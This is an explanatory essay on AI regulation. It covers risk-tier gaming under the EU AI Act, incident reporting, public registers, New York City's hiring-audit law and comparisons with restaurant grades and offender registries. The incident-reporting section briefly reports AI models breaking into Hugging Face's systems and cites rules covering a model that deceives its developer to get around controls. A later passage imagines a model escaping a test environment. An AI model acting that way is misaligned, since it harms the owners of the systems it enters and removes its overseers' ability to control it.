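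Under the AI Act, a provider that tries to game its product's risk tier will probably do so mostly through wording, since it writes the documents that define the product's intended purpose. The law firm Gowling WLG stresses in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* that a provider's materials need to be consistent, but a careful provider can word them all to support a lower tier. Numbers matter more later, when the provider of a high-risk system has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

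The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 study estimating that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the Act caps the fine at the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €5 million would risk a fine of at most €150,000.

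Suppose this company mislabels its product and, if caught, has to pay the full fine plus the €216,000 for compliance. Mislabelling is still cheaper on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 59%. For a company that could face the full €15 million fine, the threshold is 1.4%. These figures leave out lawsuits, lost customers and the possibility that an authority takes the product off the market, which might deter a small company more than the fine does.

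Nobody has measured how common risk hacking is. In 2023 appliedAI expected that companies in doubt would instead choose the high-risk category to be safe. Large firms with cautious legal departments may well do that, but a start-up that cannot afford €216,000 seems less likely to.

### Screening 1,000 systems

An invented example shows what is at stake in choosing who does the screening. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are high-risk. A neutral screener catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. The screener therefore flags 80 systems correctly, flags 90 wrongly, and misses 20. More than half of the 170 flagged systems don't belong in the high-risk tier.

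There are many wrong flags mostly because high-risk systems are rare. The language models in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* would have the same problem. Assuming a quarter of its scenarios were high-risk, the reported results imply that the models wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. Among these 1,000 systems, they would find 88 of the high-risk ones and wrongly flag about 58 others. The share of flags that were correct would drop from 82% on the benchmark to about 60%, even though the models were no worse.

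Suppose providers screen their own systems and resolve most doubts in their own favour, flagging 40% of the truly high-risk systems and only 1% of the others.

| | Neutral screener | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged | 170 | 49 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| High-risk systems missed | 20 | 60 |
| Correct labels overall | 89% | 93% |

The providers miss three times as many high-risk systems, yet they get more labels right overall. An official who judged the two methods by accuracy would choose the wrong one. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a screener who flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time.

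Whether self-screening is worse depends on what the mistakes cost. The providers flag 121 fewer systems, which saves them about €26 million at €216,000 each. But it also leaves 40 more high-risk systems outside the rules, and the harm from those systems falls on other people. The trade is worthwhile only if the rules would have prevented less than about €650,000 of harm per missed system. That could be true for a tool that ranks applicants at one small firm, but it almost certainly isn't for software that advises on drug doses in a hundred hospitals.

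Random checks would at least turn up mistakes more often under self-screening. About one in 16 of the 951 systems that the providers cleared is high-risk, compared with one in 42 of those that the neutral screener cleared. To run such checks, inspectors need to know which systems exist, and that depends largely on the public register.

### Fixing the failure rate in advance

Regulators could also take the choice of method away from companies. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate modelled on aviation, where a failure in a critical function such as flight control may occur at most once in a billion hours. Before anyone tests an AI system, a public authority would set the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions the certificate covers, ε, such as how much glare or camera noise a car's braking system must handle.

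Levy and Perl are right that engineers cannot derive δ. Choosing it is a political decision, like setting a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some deaths so that people can get around. Their scheme would force somebody to make that decision openly.

The testing needs no access to the inside of the model. For a network that has to recognise pedestrians, it works as follows.

1. The tester takes a picture in which the network correctly sees a pedestrian and makes many randomly altered copies, all within ε.
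2. The tester runs each copy through the network and records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. This works even if it never happened among the copies.
4. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no more than δ.

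On a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. Levy and Perl also describe how the method would certify automatic braking at one failure in a billion hours. They present this as a proof of concept and give no results from a real car.

The arithmetic suggests that it would not work at that level. The margin in step 4 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula in statistics. To get a margin of t, with a chance α that the certificate is wrong, the tester needs this many pictures:

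n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With α at 1% and t at one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, even if none produces a failure. Testing them at a million per second would take roughly 73,000 years. For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about 23,000 pictures, which is easy to test. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, but not that it makes their own example impossible.

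The method has other gaps. The limit in the example is per hour of driving, while the test measures a rate per altered picture, which is the kind of ambiguity that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. The test also starts only from pictures that the network gets right, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original picture. And the developer would help to set ε, which leaves some room for risk hacking, since a company could argue for a range without heavy snow.

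For language models, the bell curve often does not appear, for example when testers add typing errors to a text, and without it the formal guarantee does not hold. The method also does not assess fairness. A tool that always ranks women below equally qualified men, whatever the layout of their CVs, would get an excellent score on a consistency test.

The simpler half of the proposal doesn't need these methods. An authority could publish a definition of failure, a maximum failure rate and a set of realistic test cases, and have an independent tester draw cases at random. If the maximum is 1%, 459 cases without a failure are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the system's rate is below it, without assuming a bell curve. This would be a sensible way to check whether a CV reader extracts qualifications correctly. It would be useless for a one-in-a-billion disaster, and it can't determine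 which tier a system belongs in until somebody has decided how many failures are too many.

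## Who is told what about high-risk AI

Regulators learn of most AI systems from the companies that sell them, and other people want the same information. A rejected job applicant may want to know whether software ranked the applications, and a trade union may want to know which vendors sell such software. Laws entitle regulators, the public and affected people to different facts at different times, so a company can owe one group a long report and another nothing.

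### Reports to regulators

In the European Commission's current text of the AI Act, Article 52(1) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second case matters because training takes months.

Suppose a laboratory plans a 90-day training run of 3×10^25 operations at a steady pace. It knows from its plan that the model will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the two-week notification period presumably starts no later than the first day of training. The notification is then due by day 14, but the model doesn't pass the threshold until day 30, so the Commission learns of the model before it belongs in the upper tier, and probably long before any customer does. However, the provider only has to send information showing that the condition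 is met, which at this stage is little more than an estimate of compute, and nobody can yet test whether the model will help someone build a weapon.

The AI Office can ask for more information later. Its first formal questions, sent in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about the upper tier's duties.

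Developers of the most advanced models must also tell regulators when something goes wrong. The EU deadlines below come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
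| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, there were no reports that anyone was hurt. The break-in might still count under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have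 to report the break-in.

The EU's definition is broader, since a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to meet it. Even so, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the time, model providers' duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine them.

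California also has an unusual rule that large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model that no customer has ever used. Residents cannot request these summaries or the incident reports, because the legislature exempted both from the state's public records law.

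Some information reaches regulators without the AI provider's cooperation. The AI Office has launched one online tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and it promises to keep what whistleblowers send confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate channel for reporting the model's provider. They may well notice problems that an official reading the provider's documents would miss.

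### The missing list of models

Article 52(6) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. No such list appears to have been published by early December 2026, sixteen months after the rules for these models began to apply, and the Commission's page on Article 52 doesn't link to one. The article sets no deadline, so the Commission may not be breaking the law, but the public cannot look up which models are in the EU's upper tier.

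The Commission must know at least some of the names, since the AI Office knew which providers should get the additional questions. The Commission has to respect trade secrets when it publishes the list. That is a good reason to leave out a model's training compute, and perhaps models still in development, but a much weaker reason to leave out the name of a model that anyone can already buy.

Until the list appears, outsiders must rely on estimates like Epoch AI's, which left unclear whether 22 models were above or below the threshold. An official list of names would resolve these cases without disclosing any company's figures.

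### What developers publish under state law

American state law requires more public disclosure. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, decides on safeguards, uses outside evaluators, and protects its model weights from theft. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law therefore still allows changes like those Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, but the company has to explain them.

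Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover basic matters such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators. Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

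From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require companies to publish their frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company gives the AI Office its full framework and model reports, but publishes summaries only to the extent needed to reduce systemic risk. All providers of general-purpose models in the EU must also publish a summary of their training content, which mainly helps copyright holders. The Commission can therefore see more than any American state agency, but the public can read more about a model's dangers under California's law than under the EU's.

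### The database of high-risk systems

For systems sorted by use, the EU's main public record will be a database that *Article 71* requires the Commission to run. Under *Article 49*, the provider of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses must register itself and the system before selling it, even if it considers the system exempt because it performs only a minor task. Public authorities that use a listed high-risk system must also register that use, with summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

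The provider of a high-risk system must enter its own contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, a short description of the data and logic the system uses, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on sale. The provider must also upload its declaration of conformity and, in most cases, the instructions for use.

The database is useful to someone who already knows which product to look up. The applicants in the earlier example, where an employer used an assistant to rank 300 applications, probably don't. A vendor of hiring software has to appear in the database, but a private employer that uses the software does not, so an applicant could find every registered ranking tool in the EU without learning which employers use them. By contrast, someone who applied for welfare benefits could check whether the welfare office had registered a system.

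A separate, non-public section covers systems for police, migration and border authorities, including biometric systems in those fields. Only the Commission and certain national authorities, normally data protection supervisors, can access it. Some secrecy makes sense, since a description of how a system flags suspicious travellers could help smugglers avoid it. But the non-public entries also omit the description of the system's data and logic that public entries include, although only officials could read it. If the provider of a police system claims the exemption for minor tasks, its entry also omits the condition it relies on. Officials can demand documents separately, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

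It is not entirely clear when companies have to start registering. The July 2026 amendments (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed the first three sections of the EU AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration requirement, Article 49, is in the fifth section, which took effect on 2 August 2026. A report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* notes that companies may therefore already have to register, although registration will apparently begin only in the second half of 2027. The later date makes more sense because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the first section. Those rules do not apply to listed uses until 2 December 2027, so there is legally nothing to register before then.

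### Notices to the people affected

Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers in the EU have had to design their products to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake has to label it. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest has to label that too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission issued guidelines on these duties two weeks before they began (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). According to the Commission, more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on AI-generated content by the end of July.

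Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Providers with products already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Gao explains that deployers got no such extension for their own notices. In Gao's example, a shop whose cameras read customers' facial expressions to choose advertisements must put up a clear sign.

Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Anyone who uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. The 300 applicants do not work for the company, but they would get the second kind of notice. It only has to say that the employer is using such a system on them. It does not have to name the product, and the applicants would need the name to look it up in the database.

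These two duties start on 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not require a bank to tell a loan applicant that software scored the application, even though a customer who chats with the bank about opening hours already has a right to know that a machine is answering. The GDPR's notice rule for fully automated decisions fills only part of this gap.

### Canada's four levels

The EU has separate rules for each kind of notice. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, is simpler to follow because a system's tier determines how much the government has to disclose. It binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a permit or a benefit. It does not cover private companies.

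A department begins by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decision it affects. The answers are scored as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale is one impact level. The table gives the requirements in the 2019 version of the directive. The Treasury Board has since revised the directive several times but kept the four levels.

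| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Notice | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | General explanation of common results, for example on a web page | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Plain-language notice on the programme's website | On request after a refusal | The system may decide alone |
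| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | Published documentation of the system | With every refusal | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Same as level III | With every refusal | A person |

At levels III and IV, the documentation must describe how the system's components work, how it supports the decision, the results of any reviews or audits, and the training data. A person reading it could find grounds for an appeal. At level II, people learn little more from the notice than that a machine is involved.

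Tying disclosure to a score can also let a department avoid disclosure because it has other safeguards. The questionnaire asks about safeguards such as consultation and checks on data quality. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for these, the Treasury Board takes 15% off the system's impact score. A system that scores 55% is at level III, but the reduction lowers its score to about 47%, which puts it at level II. The department then no longer has to publish the documentation or have a person make the final decision, which are two of the most important safeguards. The European Commission avoided this problem for models with systemic risk by not letting a provider's safeguards remove a model from the tier.

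Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, which allows the kind of mislabelling that worries critics of the AI Act. But they must publish the final results of every assessment, even at level I, so outsiders can see when a department has put a system in the lowest tier and question that choice.

### The dispute over Article 49(2)

Europeans spent much of the past year arguing over Article 49(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers to register a system that is on the high-risk list even if they consider it exempt. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting this rule as part of a package of amendments to the Act. Providers would still have had to write down why they thought a system was exempt and show their reasoning to an authority on request, but they would not have had to tell anyone else that the system existed.

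The Commission argued that a system which qualifies for the exemption poses no significant risk, so making its provider register it alongside high-risk ones is disproportionate. A company that sells a tool for scheduling interviews might well resent having to register. Customers could take an entry in a "high-risk" database as a warning, and competitors could read it to find out what the company is working on. The company also has to keep the entry current and will probably have a lawyer check the wording, so registration may cost more than the official estimate.

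The best precedent for deletion comes from data protection. A 1995 directive generally required organisations in the EU to notify an authority before processing personal data. Legislators abolished this duty in the GDPR because it caused paperwork and expense without always improving protection. A database full of scheduling tools could likewise make it harder for inspectors to find the systems that matter.

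The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor nonetheless advised against the deletion in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, arguing that it would weaken accountability. Sixty civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals then wrote to EU lawmakers to object. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement by a European digital-rights network that signed the letter, warns that without registration the Act could become self-regulation, because a provider could remove itself from the high-risk category without anyone noticing. It adds that, by the Commission's own estimate, the deletion would save a company only about €100.

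In the invented screening example, providers cleared 951 systems, 60 of them wrongly. Suppose that all 951 are on the list of high-risk uses and that their providers claim the exemption. Article 49(2) would put all 951 in the database, so inspectors could choose which to check. Without it, the database would contain only the 49 systems that providers had labelled high-risk, and none of the 60 mislabelled ones. At €100 each, the 951 registrations would cost €95,100, or about €1,600 for each mislabelled system added to the database. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the €216,000 or more that a company might save by mislabelling one product.

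The comparison with the 1995 directive is not very convincing, because that directive covered most processing of personal data, while Article 49(2) covers only products in fields where legislators already expect serious harm. But supporters of the rule can easily overrate it. Only a provider that admits its system is on the list has to register and claim the exemption. A provider that words the intended purpose so that the system seems to fall outside the list doesn't register anything. A dishonest vendor would prefer that route, so the database will be better at exposing honest mistakes and overconfident legal judgments than deliberate evasion.

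Parliament and the Council kept Article 49(2) but shortened the registration form. In recital 22 of the amendments, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says that the requirements should be more proportionate. The amendments delete two items from the part of Annex VIII that covers exempt systems: a short summary of the provider's reasons for considering the system not high-risk (point 7) and the EU countries where the system is available (point 9).

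The provider still has to name itself and the product, describe the intended purpose and state which of the four conditions it relies on. These details are enough for a reader such as a trade union to spot an obvious mistake, like a vendor registering a tool for "shortlisting candidates" as a narrow procedural task. In a closer case, a reader would need the provider's reasons, which only an authority can now demand. Deleting the reasons from the entry also saves very little work, since the provider must still write its full assessment. Deleting the list of countries will mostly inconvenience national inspectors, who can no longer tell from an entry whether a product is on sale in their country.

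### Why not publish everything?

Companies may report more candidly if they expect only a regulator to read the report. A detailed description of a near-miss helps prevent the next one, but publishing it could drive customers away. Aviation authorities have long run confidential reporting schemes for this reason. Public reports can also create security risks. If a laboratory explains how its model escaped from a test environment before anyone has fixed the flaw, another developer's model or a human attacker could use the same route.

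Confidential notification works only if the regulator has the staff and the will to act on it. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for market surveillance. A company in one of the other countries could send a complete report that nobody reads. Publication lets journalists, researchers and competitors do some of the checking and see whether the regulator is doing its job, though it doesn't guarantee that they will do so or that anyone will be safer as a result.

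Legislators can allow confidentiality at first and require some disclosure later. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incident reports without naming the companies. In the European Union, investigations of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly can stay confidential, but when the Office formally decides that a company broke the rules, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty.

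Information can also go to other public bodies without becoming public. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality body could use the documentation to investigate whether a tool that ranks applicants discriminates, even if the applicants never see it.

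Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone is not enough. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Developers would have few security reasons to object, because knowing that a laboratory stopped testing after two weeks is of almost no use to an attacker, though a customer or regulator might learn a great deal from it.

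## Whether public notification reduces harm

Publishing a fact about an AI system does not make the system safer. It reduces harm only if somebody behaves differently as a result, which requires five things:

1. The company or agency publishes the information.
2. The information is accurate.
3. Someone reads it.
4. That person can act on it.
5. The action lowers harm.

If each of the five links between public notification and reduced harm holds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 17% of the time. Companies may also behave better just because they expect people to read the notifications, but only if bad news is likely to come out and hurt them. For AI, researchers have tested the first links fairly well but have hardly tested the last one.

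### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and notify candidates. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. It relies on applicants to avoid biased tools and on employers to fear bad publicity.

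Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students act as job seekers in autumn 2023 and search for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Some of the 95% of employers with no public audit may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said they were not. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when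 an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one or is ignoring the law.

The count rose only slowly. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Some employers had erased the old audit by posting the new year's audit at the same web address.

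A clearer duty would probably improve compliance, though not perfect it. Several American states require job advertisements to include a salary range, which anyone can check. *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (2025), a study on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found that roughly a quarter of the advertisements covered by these laws omitted the range.

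### What the published audits are worth

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign, but not proof, of discrimination.

Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, possibly because employers with bad results did not publish them. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer took down a report in which two ratios were below 0.8. Employers have good reason to withhold a bad audit, because it can help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting one is at most $1,500 per violation per day. In the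 later and larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

Even an honest audit can miss a lot. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, if another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio drops to 0.53. If it selected all 50 instead, the tool selected women at a higher rate than men. Under a similar worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. They admit that this assumption is extreme, and under a milder one the figure was 28%. They also found an audit based on invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which gives real applicants no information.

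### What an applicant could do

Students often failed to find the documents within 30 minutes, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. When they thought they might have found an audit report, they were right 31% of the time. According to Wright and colleagues, none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

An applicant who did understand a report had few options. The employer must tell candidates how to request another selection process, but it normally doesn't have to provide one. The applicant could also complain to the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the New York State Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's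 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

If both figures applied to ordinary complaints, 250 of every 1,000 callers with a valid objection to a posted audit would reach the department, and it would recognise the problem in about 15 of those cases. This is a rough estimate, because the department's reviews did not start from complaints. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so its record may have improved since then.

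A company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, which is one small sign that the law changed what employers do. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the tools were fairer, and nobody is auditing them. No one has shown whether the law reduced discrimination.

### Government registers

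Governments should find it easier to keep registers of the AI they use themselves, because a minister can order a department to fill in a form and most departments have no competitors to keep information from.

The Dutch register opened in December 2022. Nearly two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations, of which 5% were in the register. Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024) put the register's coverage at 2% of government algorithms with a significant impact, based on an estimate of their total number. Some authorities could not have published a full list. *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, reports that information requests to the ten largest Dutch municipalities showed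 that their own inventories were in poor shape.

The register had grown to 1,000 algorithms by July 2025, though more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, according to *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A year later, Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) reported 1,507. Part of the increase is probably due to ministries' promise to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, which is recorded in a ministerial letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen.

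In Britain, registration became mandatory for central government in February 2024, with no penalty for ignoring it. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 by early 2026. The latter also says departments met a target to publish every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, though that target did not cover tools they had not identified.

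China shows how much enforcement matters. Companies there must register to offer many public-facing algorithmic services, and some app stores have removed apps that did not comply. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, counted 5,822 registered algorithms in November 2025. That total is not directly comparable with Britain's, because China's register covers companies and Britain's covers public bodies. But a British department risks very little by staying off the register, whereas a Chinese company could lose its market. The Chinese public gets only basic facts about each algorithm, published in batches as Word documents, so the extra enforcement mainly benefits the regulator.

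### Blank fields and vanishing labels

A longer form doesn't always produce more informative entries. The American federal inventory has more of the fields that Das and Guha compared than any other register, and it is the only one that has a field for how people can appeal. On average, though, agencies had filled in only 54.9% of those fields. Singapore's entries were complete, but its form has only eight of the fields.

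Register entries often lack the most important information, such as how risks are assessed and managed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 445 "high-impact" uses among more than 3,600 in the American inventory. Of those already in operation, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. In the Netherlands, only 5% of registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment, and the impact assessment field in the Algorithm Register is empty for at least one high-risk AI system in use.

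Register entries can become more complete. A student thesis by Janssen found that 54% of the values in the early Dutch register were missing. Das and Guha's figures suggest that by 2026 Dutch authorities had filled in about 84% of the fields the study compared, although the two studies did not look at the same fields.

A system can also lose its high-risk label. American agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safety practices to their high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, and that some removed the high-impact label. Brookings had already found 32 uses that lost their high-risk status between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, including nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. The usual reason was that the AI was not "the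 principal basis" for a decision, a test the Trump administration had introduced between the two inventories. Some of these changes may be correct, but a reader who sees fewer high-impact uses cannot tell whether the government has become safer or has changed its definition. The Dutch auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

The totals are just as hard to interpret. The number of AI uses NASA reported rose from 18 to 425 in a year. The agency told FedScoop that this was mostly because it had begun reporting research projects.

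### How people react to an AI label

A notice can also reach people directly, as they interact with an AI system. Experiments show that people often react to such notices, but not in proportion to the danger.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as skilled staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. The experiment did not measure whether customers were better off without the product, so it doesn't show whether the notice protected them. The drop in sales also shows why a company might want to hide the notice.

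Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people trust a headline less, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a label saying the headline was false. A label like this protects readers from some false stories but also makes them doubt true ones.

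In other cases the label makes no measurable difference. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans arguments for various policies. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw no label.

These labels indicate only that AI was involved. A regulator's statement that a system is high-risk would give people more information and might have a stronger effect, but these experiments did not test one.

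### Restaurant hygiene grades

Direct evidence on AI is thin, so older schemes that researchers have measured better are useful comparisons. Restaurant grades come close to ideal conditions for public notification. An inspector gives the kitchen a single letter grade, the restaurant posts it in its window, and a customer who dislikes it can eat somewhere else nearby.

Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grade cards in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was the standard example of a disclosure rule that reduced harm.

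Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and the cards' apparent effect on illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards appeared, so admissions there were bound to drop afterwards. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. This removes the best evidence that the cards prevented illness, though it does not prove that they were useless.

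Restaurant grades can also be uninformative. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a good score in New York was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be later. New York's grading also shifted inspectors' time from serious hazards to disputes over grades. An AI authority that has to hear appeals over labels could have the same problem.

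AI lacks most of the features that make public grades suitable for restaurants. A restaurant's kitchen is in one place and can sicken only its own customers, but a model may run in thousands of products at once, and its provider can replace it overnight while the old grade stays up. Job applicants usually can't choose another employer as easily as diners can choose another restaurant. If restaurant grade cards had no measurable effect on illness, I would not expect an entry in an online database to do more to reduce harm by changing consumers' choices.

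### Registers of sex offenders

American sex offender registers are the clearest example of public notification that assumes each person's risk is stable. The Adam Walsh Act of 2006 assigns people to tiers based mainly on their offence of conviction, and the tier determines whether they stay on the register for 15 years, 25 years or life.

*The Adam Walsh Act* (Zgoba et al., 2016) followed 1,789 adult sexual offenders released from prison in Minnesota, New Jersey, Florida and South Carolina. About 5% had another recorded sexual offence within five years, and about 10% within ten. The federal tiers did not predict who would reoffend, except in Florida, where people in higher tiers reoffended less. The states' own older tiers predicted reoffending better, as did actuarial scores, which add up points for facts such as age and earlier offences.

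Legislators had sorted people by an easily checked fact that reflects how serious the past offence was. Training compute and intended purpose are also easy to check, at least for an inspector with access to the company's records. The offender study shows that a label based on such a fact can be legally correct for every person on the list and still be useless for predicting future risk. It also shows that better measurement can help, so it is evidence against these particular tiers more than against sorting by risk in general.

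States did not all begin police registration and public notification at the same time, which let Prescott and Rockoff (2011) estimate the effects separately in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* Using crime data from 15 states, they found that giving offenders' information to the police reduced reported sex offences by about 13% for a register of average size. The drop was mostly in offences against people the offender knew. Telling the public seemed to deter people who were not yet on a register, but it may have made those already on one more likely to reoffend. Their explanation is that someone who cannot find work, housing or friends has less to lose.

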